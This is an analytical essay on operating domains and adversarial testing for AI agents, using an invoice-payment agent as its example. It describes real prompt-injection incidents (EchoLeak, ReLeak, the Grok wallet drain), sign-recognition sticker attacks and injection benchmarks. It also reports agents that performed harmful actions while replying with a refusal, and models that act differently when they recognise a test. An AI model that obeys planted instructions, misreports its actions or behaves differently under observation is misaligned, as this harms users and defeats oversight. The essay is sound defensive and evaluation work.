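The task row is the most open to argument. The agent filled in a payment form, which the row permits. The company could argue that the agent exceeded its task, because in many accounts departments changing a supplier's bank details is a separate job with its own procedure. But the agent didn't change the supplier's record, and it has no tool for doing so.

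This attack also works without anything that resembles a command. The attacker could leave out the request and print the new account number at the bottom of the page, where invoices normally have one. An agent that never obeyed instructions in a document would still have to decide which of the two numbers to copy. Fraudsters used this trick on human clerks long before companies had agents. The situations in $D$ but outside $C$ therefore include more than prompt injection.

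An honest supplier that had changed banks might send an identical PDF, and paying the new account would then be correct. The two invoices would have the same seven values and the same content, so even a perfect reader of the PDF couldn't tell them apart. They would differ only in who sent them, which the company would have to find out from somewhere other than the email.

### Conditions that held in real incidents

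Products rarely come with a written domain, so anyone sorting incidents this way has to infer the attributes from how the product worked.

The 2025 EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good example because many conditions held at once. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker only had to send an employee an ordinary-looking, malware-free email. When the employee later asked Copilot a normal work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details in an image's address, and the employee's software passed them on when it tried to load the image.

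The user was an authorised employee with permission to see the data, and the email had arrived through the usual channel. The image request also went to an approved domain, because it used a Microsoft service that fetched pages from elsewhere. An attribute such as "connects only to approved domains" would have appeared satisfied while the data left the company. Microsoft had defences against this kind of attack, including a filter for injected prompts, but the people who found the attack got past each of them.

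The security firm Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025, and Microsoft completed its fix in May, before the public disclosure. Nobody found evidence of real attacks. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

On 3 December 2026, after that fix, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from the same product with an email that nobody has to open. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Copilot again retrieved the email in response to a legitimate request, and that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November. The researchers who found ReLeak know of no use against real victims, although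 the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a campaign.

Somebody lost money in an attack on 4 May 2026 that used Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts on X. Bankrbot gives a wallet to every X account that interacts with it, including the account of the chatbot Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that a membership token had widened the transfer rights of Grok's wallet before the attack. The attacker posted an encoded message, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The reply contained a payment command addressed to Bankrbot, and Bankrbot sent away tokens worth between 155,000 and 200,000 dollars.

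The command came from the account that controlled the wallet, the wallet had the necessary rights, and Bankrbot supported transfers of this kind. But no one with a right to the tokens had decided to send them. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored replies from Grok to stop one model from passing injected commands to another, but the developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent. The main developer later reported that 80% of the money had come back.

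An outside instruction can also come from a respectable company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) described a developer whose agent was using the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services. After about an hour of normal use, some calls returned a long text addressed to the agent, with a request for the user's login name and internet address and the agent's task and operating instructions. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, so the tool and the provider were genuine.

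Alibaba confirmed that it sent such responses as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning them as prompts. The developer's agent supplied none of the information. This was a self-interested environment, since Alibaba wanted to protect its service and had no evident wish to make the agent fail. The user who approved the tool knew who would answer its calls, but had no guarantee that every answer would serve the user's interests.

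### Whether the agent has left its domain

The bank-details case can be described in two ways: the invoice agent left its domain when it met a fraudulent invoice, or it stayed inside its domain and failed there. If the attacker forged the sender's address, the first description is correct, because the message didn't really come from an approved address, although the agent's readings didn't show this. If the attacker used a stolen mailbox, the address is genuine and all seven statements are true, so both descriptions are plausible.

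The wording of ISO 21448 favours classifying a failure as inside the domain when an attacker leaves every listed attribute satisfied. The standard uses "designed" to mean "specified", so a situation that meets every specified condition is inside the domain, even if the people who wrote the conditions did not intend to include it. ISO calls the cause of such a failure an insufficiency of specification.

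Reading the ODD by its purpose suggests that the agent has left it. The company designed the agent to pay suppliers for goods, not to send a supplier's money to a thief. People normally interpret instructions with this much common sense, and no list can name every circumstance its writers would have excluded if asked. An auditor can use Shakeri's terms to record both views, by saying that the fraudulent invoice is inside the ODD specification but outside the ODD.

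Whether the event is called a domain exit or a failure, the agent should fall back by preparing no payment and putting the invoice in the clerk's queue. ISO's definition of fallback covers the response to a failure, to the detection of a functional insufficiency and to potentially hazardous behaviour, and it gives a domain exit as an example. The label does affect what would trigger the fallback. A monitor that checks for exits compares the conditions with the seven rows, finds no mismatch, and lets the payment through. Calling the event a failure directs attention to the agent's behaviour, such as a payment to an account the company has never used.

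The label matters more for responsibility. If the agent failed inside its domain, whoever declared that it works under those conditions is the obvious person to answer for it. If it left the domain, suspicion shifts to whoever ran it there, since ISO counts switching a system on outside its domain as misuse. That would be unfair to the accounts staff, who only let the agent process an invoice that met every condition. The attacker's conduct isn't misuse in ISO's sense either.

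Suppose the company had bought the agent from a vendor. Under the reading by purpose, the vendor could say after every successful attack that it never designed the agent for that. $D$ would then equal $C$ by definition, so the domain could never be wrong and the buyer could learn nothing from it in advance. This is a strong reason to prefer ISO's reading for settling who is responsible. The reading by purpose is more useful earlier, during drafting, when the writers can compare what they meant with what they wrote.

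ISO's reading gives vendors a reason to add a line that excludes "malicious content". Such a line would protect the vendor, but the buyer has no way to check whether it covers an invoice when one arrives.

CryptoSlate presents the Bankrbot loss as a failure of control, in which a model can do ordinary work while the system around it gives the output too much authority. This fits the published facts better than the account in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, which attributes the loss to a malfunction of the AI system. Such loose language can confuse the issue further, because in the terms of the vehicle standards Bankrbot had a gap in its specification rather than a fault.

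### Requests disguised as in-domain

If the domain is defined by purpose, an agent would need to notice when it has left the domain even though every listed attribute is still satisfied. *OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability by measuring how often each of 21 agents built for specific purposes declined requests outside its purpose. Each agent was a language model given written instructions that set out its role, what it should and shouldn't do, and how to decline anything else.

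The plain off-topic requests were 3,351 multiple-choice questions on factual subjects from a standard benchmark. To create the disguised requests, another language model rewrote each question to resemble the agent's normal work without changing the underlying problem. For example, a clinic's scheduling assistant might receive an algebra problem phrased as a question about appointments. A separate model compared the rewritten questions with the originals and judged the core content to be the same in 98.55% of cases.

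Across 20 open-weight models (models anyone can download), the agents failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of the plain requests and 70.72% of the disguised ones. In English, the results varied among four of the larger models.

| Model | Accepted legitimate requests | Refused plain off-topic requests | Refused disguised requests | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
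| Mistral (24B) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% | 73.33 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate $AR$ and the refusal rate $RR$,

$$OS = \frac{2 \cdot AR \cdot RR}{AR + RR},$$

where $RR$ is the average of the two refusal rates. That average makes sense if plain and disguised requests are equally common, but a hostile user would send only disguised ones. With the disguised rate alone as $RR$, Qwen-3's score drops from 77.77 to about 44.5, while Mistral's drops only to about 74.8. Mistral's advantage has a price, since it turned away more than a quarter of the legitimate requests.

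These figures come from models that date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The most useful result for an auditor is probably how strongly the wording affected whether a model refused. Qwen-3 refused almost every plain question but answered most of the same questions when they were disguised. When the researchers translated the disguised questions into Hindi, it refused 61.57% of them. An agent's own judgement that a text belongs to its task was therefore weak evidence that the task attribute was satisfied.

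The test is much weaker evidence about hostile content, because the user disguised the request. A user is a principal, and the agent should decline a principal's off-topic request. When a hostile instruction arrives in an invoice, the agent should continue the principal's task or pass it to a clerk, without following the instruction. An agent could refuse every disguised algebra problem and still pay the thief's account, because a request about bank details is on topic for an invoice. The 70.72% is therefore not an estimate of how often prompt injection succeeds.

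The disguised requests that Lei and colleagues call "adaptive" were adapted only to each agent's subject. The model that wrote them got no information about which ones an agent refused, so it couldn't use a refusal to write a better one.

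## Testing with attackers who adapt

An auditor can read a domain row by row to see where an attack might get through. To find out whether one will, someone has to attack the system on purpose and count the results. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. A rate of 5% can be good or very bad, depending on whether it counts attempts or tasks, who the attackers were and what they knew.

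### Stickers on cars that people can buy

For years, researchers have made stickers that stop a recognition model from detecting a traffic sign, but they have mostly tested them on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such stickers on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States.

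The team used three published attacks, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, to try to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from four cars. Carmakers don't publish their recognition software, so an attacker has to design the sticker on a public model and hope that it also works on the car. The researchers used two public models for each attack. One car recognised both signs and the other three recognised one each, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two models, that came to 30 tests. They drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

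The attack worked on every run in two of the 30 tests, both times by hiding a stop sign from the same car, and failed on every run in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on research models that the attackers had not designed their attacks for.

That average is a fair measure of the threat these stickers pose to cars in general, but it understates the risk to the owner of the one vulnerable car. An attacker who has tried all six stop-sign stickers on that model will use only the two that work.

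### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Part of the explanation may be that many cars store the signs they detect. Wang, Xie and colleagues held up a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

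To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign and store it. To fake a sign, an attacker needs only one such moment. Suppose the car has $m$ chances to store a sign as it approaches, and the attack works at each one with probability $x$, independently of the others. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1 - x)^m.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. Averaging the results over all frames of a video would give 50% for both.

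The number of chances depends on the driving. If the car can first detect the sign at distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, then $m = d/(vt)$, so a faster car has fewer chances and is easier to deceive by hiding. An attack also works better at some distances than at others. The researchers therefore divided the approach into $n$ equal stretches, measured the success rate $f_i$ in each, and calculated

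$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}.$$

They applied this to printed stickers they had tested outdoors on research models, with an attacker who has full access to the model.

| Hiding attack | Average over video frames | Calculated success if the car stores signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Another attack by SIB's inventors fakes a stop sign. Its average success over video frames, the usual measure, was only about a third of the hiding attack's. But its calculated success against a car that stores signs was 87.6%, higher than the hiding attack's, so the usual measure had ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

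Storing signs can't fully explain the results on the roof. The one car that didn't store signs resisted all six stickers, and the car that failed does store them. Differences in recognition software between brands probably matter at least as much. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since every sticker worked on either all three runs or none.

The team drove the cars only past hidden signs, so it calculated its figures for faked signs. UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the study does not make this distinction and presents both kinds of attack as demonstrated.

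In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove two production cars past images that look to people like advertising or street art. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a sign that did not exist, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing. Of 121 people shown a set of images, only 21% took the researchers' fake stop sign for a real one.

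The difference between this 97% and the earlier 6.67% doesn't show that cars have become worse, because the cars, the attacks and the aims were all different. But the result fits the calculation. It also means that anyone who concluded from the 2024 study that such attacks rarely work on commercial cars could safely rely on that conclusion for only about a year.

### From a fooled component to a misbehaving car

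An attack can fool a car's detector without causing an accident. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether stickers that fool a detector also make a car run a stop sign. They printed the stickers, measured outdoors how often four detectors missed the sign at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with its own tracking, planning and braking. The most effective attack fooled its detector 71.2% of the time. The simulated car still stopped in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

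The attack worked mainly at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. One sticker cut the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% when the sign was 20 to 25 metres away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign 90.4% of the time. By the time the car had to brake, its software was already tracking the sign.

In a poster, Wang, Luo and colleagues describe redesigning the stickers to take the car's braking distance into account, which raised the rate of violations by around 70 percentage points. Against each of three detectors, there was a speed at which the car ran the sign in every run. The redesigned stickers fooled the detectors only 17 to 21 percentage points more often than the old ones, but the car went from no violations to many. The original result held only for the stickers that existed in 2023, and an auditor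 who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the rest of the car protects it from a weak detector.

Component tests can also miss dangers. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026) reports tests of 72 kinds of disturbance, such as rain, glare and sensor noise, applied first to recorded data and then to the live sensors of a Volkswagen on a city street. Some disturbances that looked mild on the recordings made the real car leave its lane or collide with something, while others that looked severe had little visible effect. On the street, each steering error changes the camera's later images, whereas a recording stays the same however badly the model steers. Nobody was attacking the car, so the study is evidence only about test methods.

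Many studies of attacks still test a single component rather than the whole system. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered road video given to a model that estimates the distance to the car ahead. At ranges under 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.3 metres, while the strongest attack caused an average error of more than 34 metres. But these estimates didn't control a car's brakes, so a carmaker can't use the results to predict how many crashes to expect.

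Some driving systems may come to rely on models that interpret text as well as images, and attackers can mislead these models with written words. In one test in *CHAI* (2025), researchers showed GPT-4o a road with a real stop sign and asked what the vehicle should do. The model recommended stopping. When they added their own sign, it recommended turning left, although the stop sign was still fully visible. The model had read both signs but followed the added one, much as an agent might obey an instruction in an invoice.

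### Fixed sets and adaptive attackers

The three sticker attacks were a fixed set, meaning their inventors had finished them before the test began. Fixed sets take few resources to run, test every system the same way, and show whether an earlier repair still works after an update. But a developer can learn to stop those particular attacks without getting much better at stopping others.

An adaptive attacker observes the defence and changes the attack in response, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did when they took the braking distance into account. How far an attacker can adapt depends on how many attempts they get and what they learn from each. Some learn only whether the attack worked, while others can read the agent's answer or practise on their own copy. Reports can use "adaptive" to mean much less than this, as OFFTOPICEVAL did.

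*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 environments in 14 domains, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal that have the same tools as the originals but no real money or mail. Of its 6,682 tasks, 2,806 have no attacker and test whether the agent is useful. In another 1,998, an honest user gives the agent a task and a third party tries to divert the agent. In the remaining 1,878, the user is the attacker.

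The attacker is another AI agent, which receives a malicious goal, such as getting an unauthorised payment made, and tries to make a victim agent carry it out. A program checks the simulated environment to see whether the payment went through. If it didn't, a model analyses the failure and the attacking agent tries again, up to ten times. The researchers took attacks that had succeeded against one victim, an agent running GPT-5.1, and replayed them unchanged against eight others. The attacker therefore adapted only to the first agent, and the other eight faced a fixed set of attacks.

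The next table shows, for five of the eight agents, the share of attacked tasks in which the third party reached the goal. The same model can appear in different agent programs.

| Agent program and model | All domains | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini-3-Pro | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 40.4% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 7.1% |
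| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 15.5% |

Almost all of the agents refused when the researchers directly asked them to carry out the malicious goals. A developer who had tested only with direct requests would have reported a rate near zero for every agent in the table.

The two rows for GPT-5.2 differ by 11 percentage points, so the program around a model matters as well as the model. The domain can matter more. Claude Code's average rate was 25.2%, but its rate was 0% on research tasks and 56% on coding tasks. The company with the invoice agent should look at the finance column first, but its agent also reads email, and the researchers found communication tools such as Gmail more vulnerable than payment tools. They also found that attacks planted in an agent's tools or stored skills succeeded more often than those planted in the content it read. A supplier can usually reach only the content,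 so an overall average includes attacks it couldn't carry out.

The percentages are higher than they would be for a random selection of attempts, because the researchers selected attacks that had worked on the GPT-5.1 agent. But nobody adapted the attacks to Claude Code or Gemini, and an attacker who did so would probably do better. The ranking may also favour the agents that differ most from the GPT-5.1 agent. Chen, Liu and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, although in their results OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 has a lower rate against third parties. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

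### Attempts, tasks and repetition

Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 1%, but the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if all the successes came in the same scenario, which leaves the owner with one serious vulnerability to fix. It is 100% if each scenario had one success, which means a persistent attacker could succeed in any of them.

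A large public competition came close to the second pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts, more than 60,000, made an agent break its rules. The researchers then made a benchmark from the strongest attacks, and nearly every agent tested on it broke its rules for most of the target behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. A developer could have accurately quoted the 3%, but most readers would have underestimated how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

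If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

For $p = 1\%$, an attacker who sends $k = 100$ emails has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is just under 10% with 10 emails and 87% with 200.

Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure can be much lower or higher than 63%. It is lower when scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the share of the $N$ scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

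$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - p_i)^k.$$

In an extreme case, attacks always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each scenario succeed in only 1% of scenarios, because repeating an attack doesn't change the outcome. When the average is 1%, the share of scenarios in which at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is between 1% and 63%.

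If each attack has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, but the chance can be higher when attackers learn. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance and each failure raises the chance of the next by 0.1 percentage points. The hundredth attempt then has a chance of about 11%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 is over 99%. Defenders can learn too, for instance by blocking a sender after the third strange invoice, but this helps only if the attacker practises on the defender's own system. An attacker with a copy of the same model can test 99 unsuccessful files privately and send the company only the one that worked.

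### What developers report

Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that repeated attacks can be far from independent. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and in about a fifth of them all 200 attempts failed. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.6, released later that month, as about as resistant as Opus 4.6.

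Several newer models have followed. Digital Applied (2026) took figures for coding agents from the system card (a safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June. The Decoder reported on the system card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July.

| Date (2026) | Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| February | Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
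| February | Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| June | Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| June | Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| July | Opus 5 | Web browsing | 0% over 129 scenarios |
| July | Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |

The coding rate seems to have risen between February and June, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the later models are weaker, because a stronger attacker would also raise the rate. The rows are comparable only if the test stayed the same. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a share of attempts, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is a share of scenarios, it already includes the 200 attempts and is a very good result.

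Progress on a single test is easier to judge. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, with Fable 5 in between at 2.8%. The browsing result is also impressive, although by the rule of three the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

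Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A company that upgrades its agent's model can't assume the old figure still applies, even if the new model is better in most respects.

### Testing the wrong thing

A test can be adaptive and correctly counted but still use a different configuration from the system in use. The version of Fable that customers get can pass a request to an older model when a safeguard flags it. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model. Testers who attacked only the main model would have found no successful attacks, but customers would still have been exposed. The invoice agent needs a test with the same model, instructions, tools and safeguards that the company will use, including whatever takes over when one of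 them fails.

Tests can also be scored incorrectly. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents built with the software kits from OpenAI and Google often carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal. Someone who graded only the final message would have counted these cases as successful defences. A test of the invoice agent therefore has to be scored by what is in the payment queue, not by what the agent wrote.

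The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic examined the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the analysis linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These were audits of general behaviour, not injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse. If awareness of a test makes an agent more suspicious of documents, injection tests will underestimate how often attacks succeed. The company can reduce the problem by mixing the testers' invoices with a normal day's post and giving the test suppliers ordinary names and a history of past orders.

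### What a low rate supports

Suppose the company hires four testers to attack a full copy of the invoice agent. They know its instructions, its tools and all seven attributes of its domain, and every invoice they send must satisfy all seven. The company gives them 20 scenarios, each with its own aim, such as a payment to the wrong account or the disclosure of another supplier's prices. They make 50 attempts at each scenario and may change their approach after every failure. Ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Eight redirect a payment to a new bank account, and two get an invoice paid without a matching order.

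The attacks had an overall success rate of 1%, but all the successes came from two of the 20 scenarios. In one, an invoice written to redirect a payment worked on 16% of attempts. If that rate held, an attacker who sent 20 such invoices would have a 97% chance of redirecting at least one payment. The rate in the other scenario was 4%. The company can see what to repair from a list of rates by scenario, but not from the average.

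After the repair, the company should keep the ten successful files and run them again whenever it changes the agent. These files are now a fixed set, so if all ten fail, the company knows only that the agent resists those ten. To find out whether the repair also stops other attacks, the testers have to learn what the repair is and try to get around it.

The results from the 18 scenarios without a successful attack are the easiest to overstate. With no successes in 50 attempts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of similar attempts at about 6%. At that rate, 20 more independent attempts would have a 71% chance of at least one success. So a system could withstand all 50 attempts even if a persistent attacker of the same skill would probably defeat it within a month.

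The company can still use the result when it rates the feasibility of these attacks, as long as it records that four testers with full knowledge of the agent made 50 attempts at each of 18 aims and none succeeded. It can also use the results to compare two versions of the agent, provided that equally capable attackers get the same number of attempts against each version.

Differences between settings can justify a narrower domain. The February figures for Opus 4.6 would have given a company good reason to let it work in a restricted coding environment but not let it operate a computer on which strangers' text could appear. The zero for coding would not have justified adding "resists prompt injection" to the agent's description, because every test limits the attacker's skill, knowledge and number of attempts, and that phrase doesn't include those limits.

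## Writing the attacker into the domain description

No test can justify writing "resists prompt injection" in an agent's domain, so the agent's owner needs another way to account for attackers in writing. The owner can either keep the domain as a description of ordinary conditions and attach a separate security case, the counterpart of a safety case, or make the attacker part of the domain.

### Two documents or one

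A separate security case keeps the domain short enough for an accountant to read and the results of tests on ordinary invoices easy to interpret. Attack methods change faster than file formats and payment limits, and with a separate case the company can respond to new attacks without reopening a domain that its staff, insurer and auditor have agreed on. The security case may also contain details, such as the ten files that fooled the agent, that the company shouldn't show to everyone who needs to know what the agent does.

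But people act on the domain description. A manager who wants to connect the agent to a second mailbox will look at the seven rows, see that this mailbox also receives English PDF invoices for less than 5,000 euros, and go ahead. The security case may assume that only the accounts staff can add addresses to the list of approved suppliers, but the manager has no reason to open the security case. Leaving attackers out of the description also doesn't exclude them from the domain. On ISO's reading, a malicious invoice that satisfies every row is inside the domain, so the company has made a promise about it without checking.

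A domain description can reasonably leave out attackers if something else keeps them away from the agent's inputs, as with an agent that reads only the company's own electricity meters. For an agent that reads mail from strangers, the description should at least cover what an attacker can write and what the agent can do after reading it. The evidence that the defences work can stay in the security case.

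### Listing surfaces and assets

In a 2023 paper that reappeared as a preprint in June 2026, Khlaaf argued for treating threats as a type of hazard and proposed a domain taxonomy for AI systems. Its five main categories are application, users and agents, vector, protected characteristics, and assets. "Vector" means attack surface, which includes sensors, input data, training data, the model and its interfaces. Assets include data, computing power, money and people. Assessors have to consider every category, even where they see no risk, and carry out a new assessment for each application.

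This would improve the invoice agent's domain. An auditor would enter "input data" as a vector and "monetary" as an asset, and would probably then ask whether the input data can affect the money. But the taxonomy has no place to record who can write the input data. Its list of users and agents includes end users, data owners and nine roles for a human in the loop, but not an outsider who sends the agent a document.

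The entries also lack permitted values. A rainfall attribute is useful because it has a limit, but the "input data" entry is the same whether an agent opens only files from its organization's staff or files from anyone. Khlaaf calls the taxonomy a baseline and encourages additions, so a domain description could include a column for who can write to each surface.

### Listing permitted responses

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a domain for agents that defend computer networks, for example by disconnecting an infected machine. They define it as

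$$\mathrm{ODD}_{\mathrm{sec}} \subseteq \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{P},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ stands for classes of assets, $\mathcal{T}$ for time windows, $\mathcal{D}$ for levels of data sensitivity and $\mathcal{P}$ for permitted responses. The next table shortens their worked example.

| Dimension | Authorised | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines | Customer-facing services |
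| Time | Supervised normal operation | Maintenance and migration |
| Data | Public and internal | Trade secrets and sensitive personal data |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

The responses row is the main improvement on a vehicle's domain, which mostly describes the surroundings. If ordinary software enforces this row, even an attacker who completely deceives the agent can't make it revoke everyone's credentials.

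An attacker may be able to widen the domain. Kang and colleagues add a rule that permits some normally forbidden combinations in special circumstances. For example, signs of a severe ransomware attack, together with a fresh attestation (recent evidence that a system is in a trustworthy state), may temporarily let the agent isolate production machines. If an attacker can fake the signs of ransomware, only the attestation requirement prevents them from widening the domain this way.

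The paper calls the agent's environment adversarial, but it doesn't describe an attacker, and both of its scenarios are accidents. In one, the agent mistakes an approved bulk migration of files for ransomware and cuts off a service that customers use. In the other, clocks drift during maintenance, so valid one-time login codes stop working. The agent takes the failed logins for an attack and locks legitimate users out across the organisation.

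An attacker could cause the same lockout by entering wrong codes on purpose. The proposed flag that tells the agent about maintenance wouldn't help, because no maintenance would be under way. Another proposed remedy, taking organisation-wide revocation away from the agent, would work against both the drifting clocks and the attacker. Kang and colleagues worked through these scenarios on paper, so there are no measurements of the framework's performance.

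### The design basis threat

US nuclear regulations have included a formal description of the attacker, called the design basis threat, since 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* describes it as the general attributes of adversaries against whom a plant must defend "with high assurance". The commission describes the attacker, each plant designs its own defence, and the commission reviews the plans. Sabotage and the theft of nuclear material have separate descriptions, according to the commission's *Threat Assessment*. These cover attributes such as the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, but the details are classified, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) explains.

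The commission reviews the threat regularly. Its 2007 revision added provisions on coordinated groups, suicide attacks and cyber threats. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the revision did not add attacks from the air. A written description of the attacker lets people see such omissions and argue about them.

Security rules also cost money, which gives operators a reason to want weaker ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes more flexible rules and estimates that the whole package would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that plant owners could dramatically weaken their protection. The owner of an invoice agent has a similar incentive and no regulator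 to describe the attacker. Someone other than the agent's developers should write that description, because the developers have less work to do if it assumes a weak attacker.

Not everything in a design basis threat suits an agent. The number of attackers matters to armed guards, but one person can send the same PDF a thousand times. A company also can't measure an attacker's skill as it can measure rainfall, so it wouldn't notice when somebody exceeded a stated level. It is easier to describe what the attacker has access to. For the invoice agent, the description could contain four statements:

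- The attacker can send any PDF from the real mailbox of any approved supplier, as often as they like.
- The attacker knows the agent's instructions and its domain.
- The attacker can't change purchase orders, delivery records or supplier records.
- Nobody on the accounts staff helps the attacker.

The company has to keep the last two assumptions true by other means, such as access rights and background checks. If either is false, the domain supports no conclusion about what an attack could do.

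### Conditions that hold whatever the attacker writes

Some conditions stay true whatever text the attacker sends. The tools row in the original invoice domain is one such condition, since no invoice can give the agent a web browser. But the row is too broad, because the payment tool accepts any account number.

Let $U$ be the set of texts the attacker can send and $a(u)$ the action that the agent takes after reading text $u$. If ordinary software blocks every action outside a permitted set $P$, and $H(a)$ is the harm that an action causes, then

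$$\max_{u \in U} H(a(u)) \le \max_{a \in P} H(a).$$

The right-hand side depends on neither the text nor the model, so a cleverer injection can't raise it. The company can calculate it by going through the permitted actions one by one. The formula covers a single action, so limiting a month's losses also requires limiting how often the agent can act.

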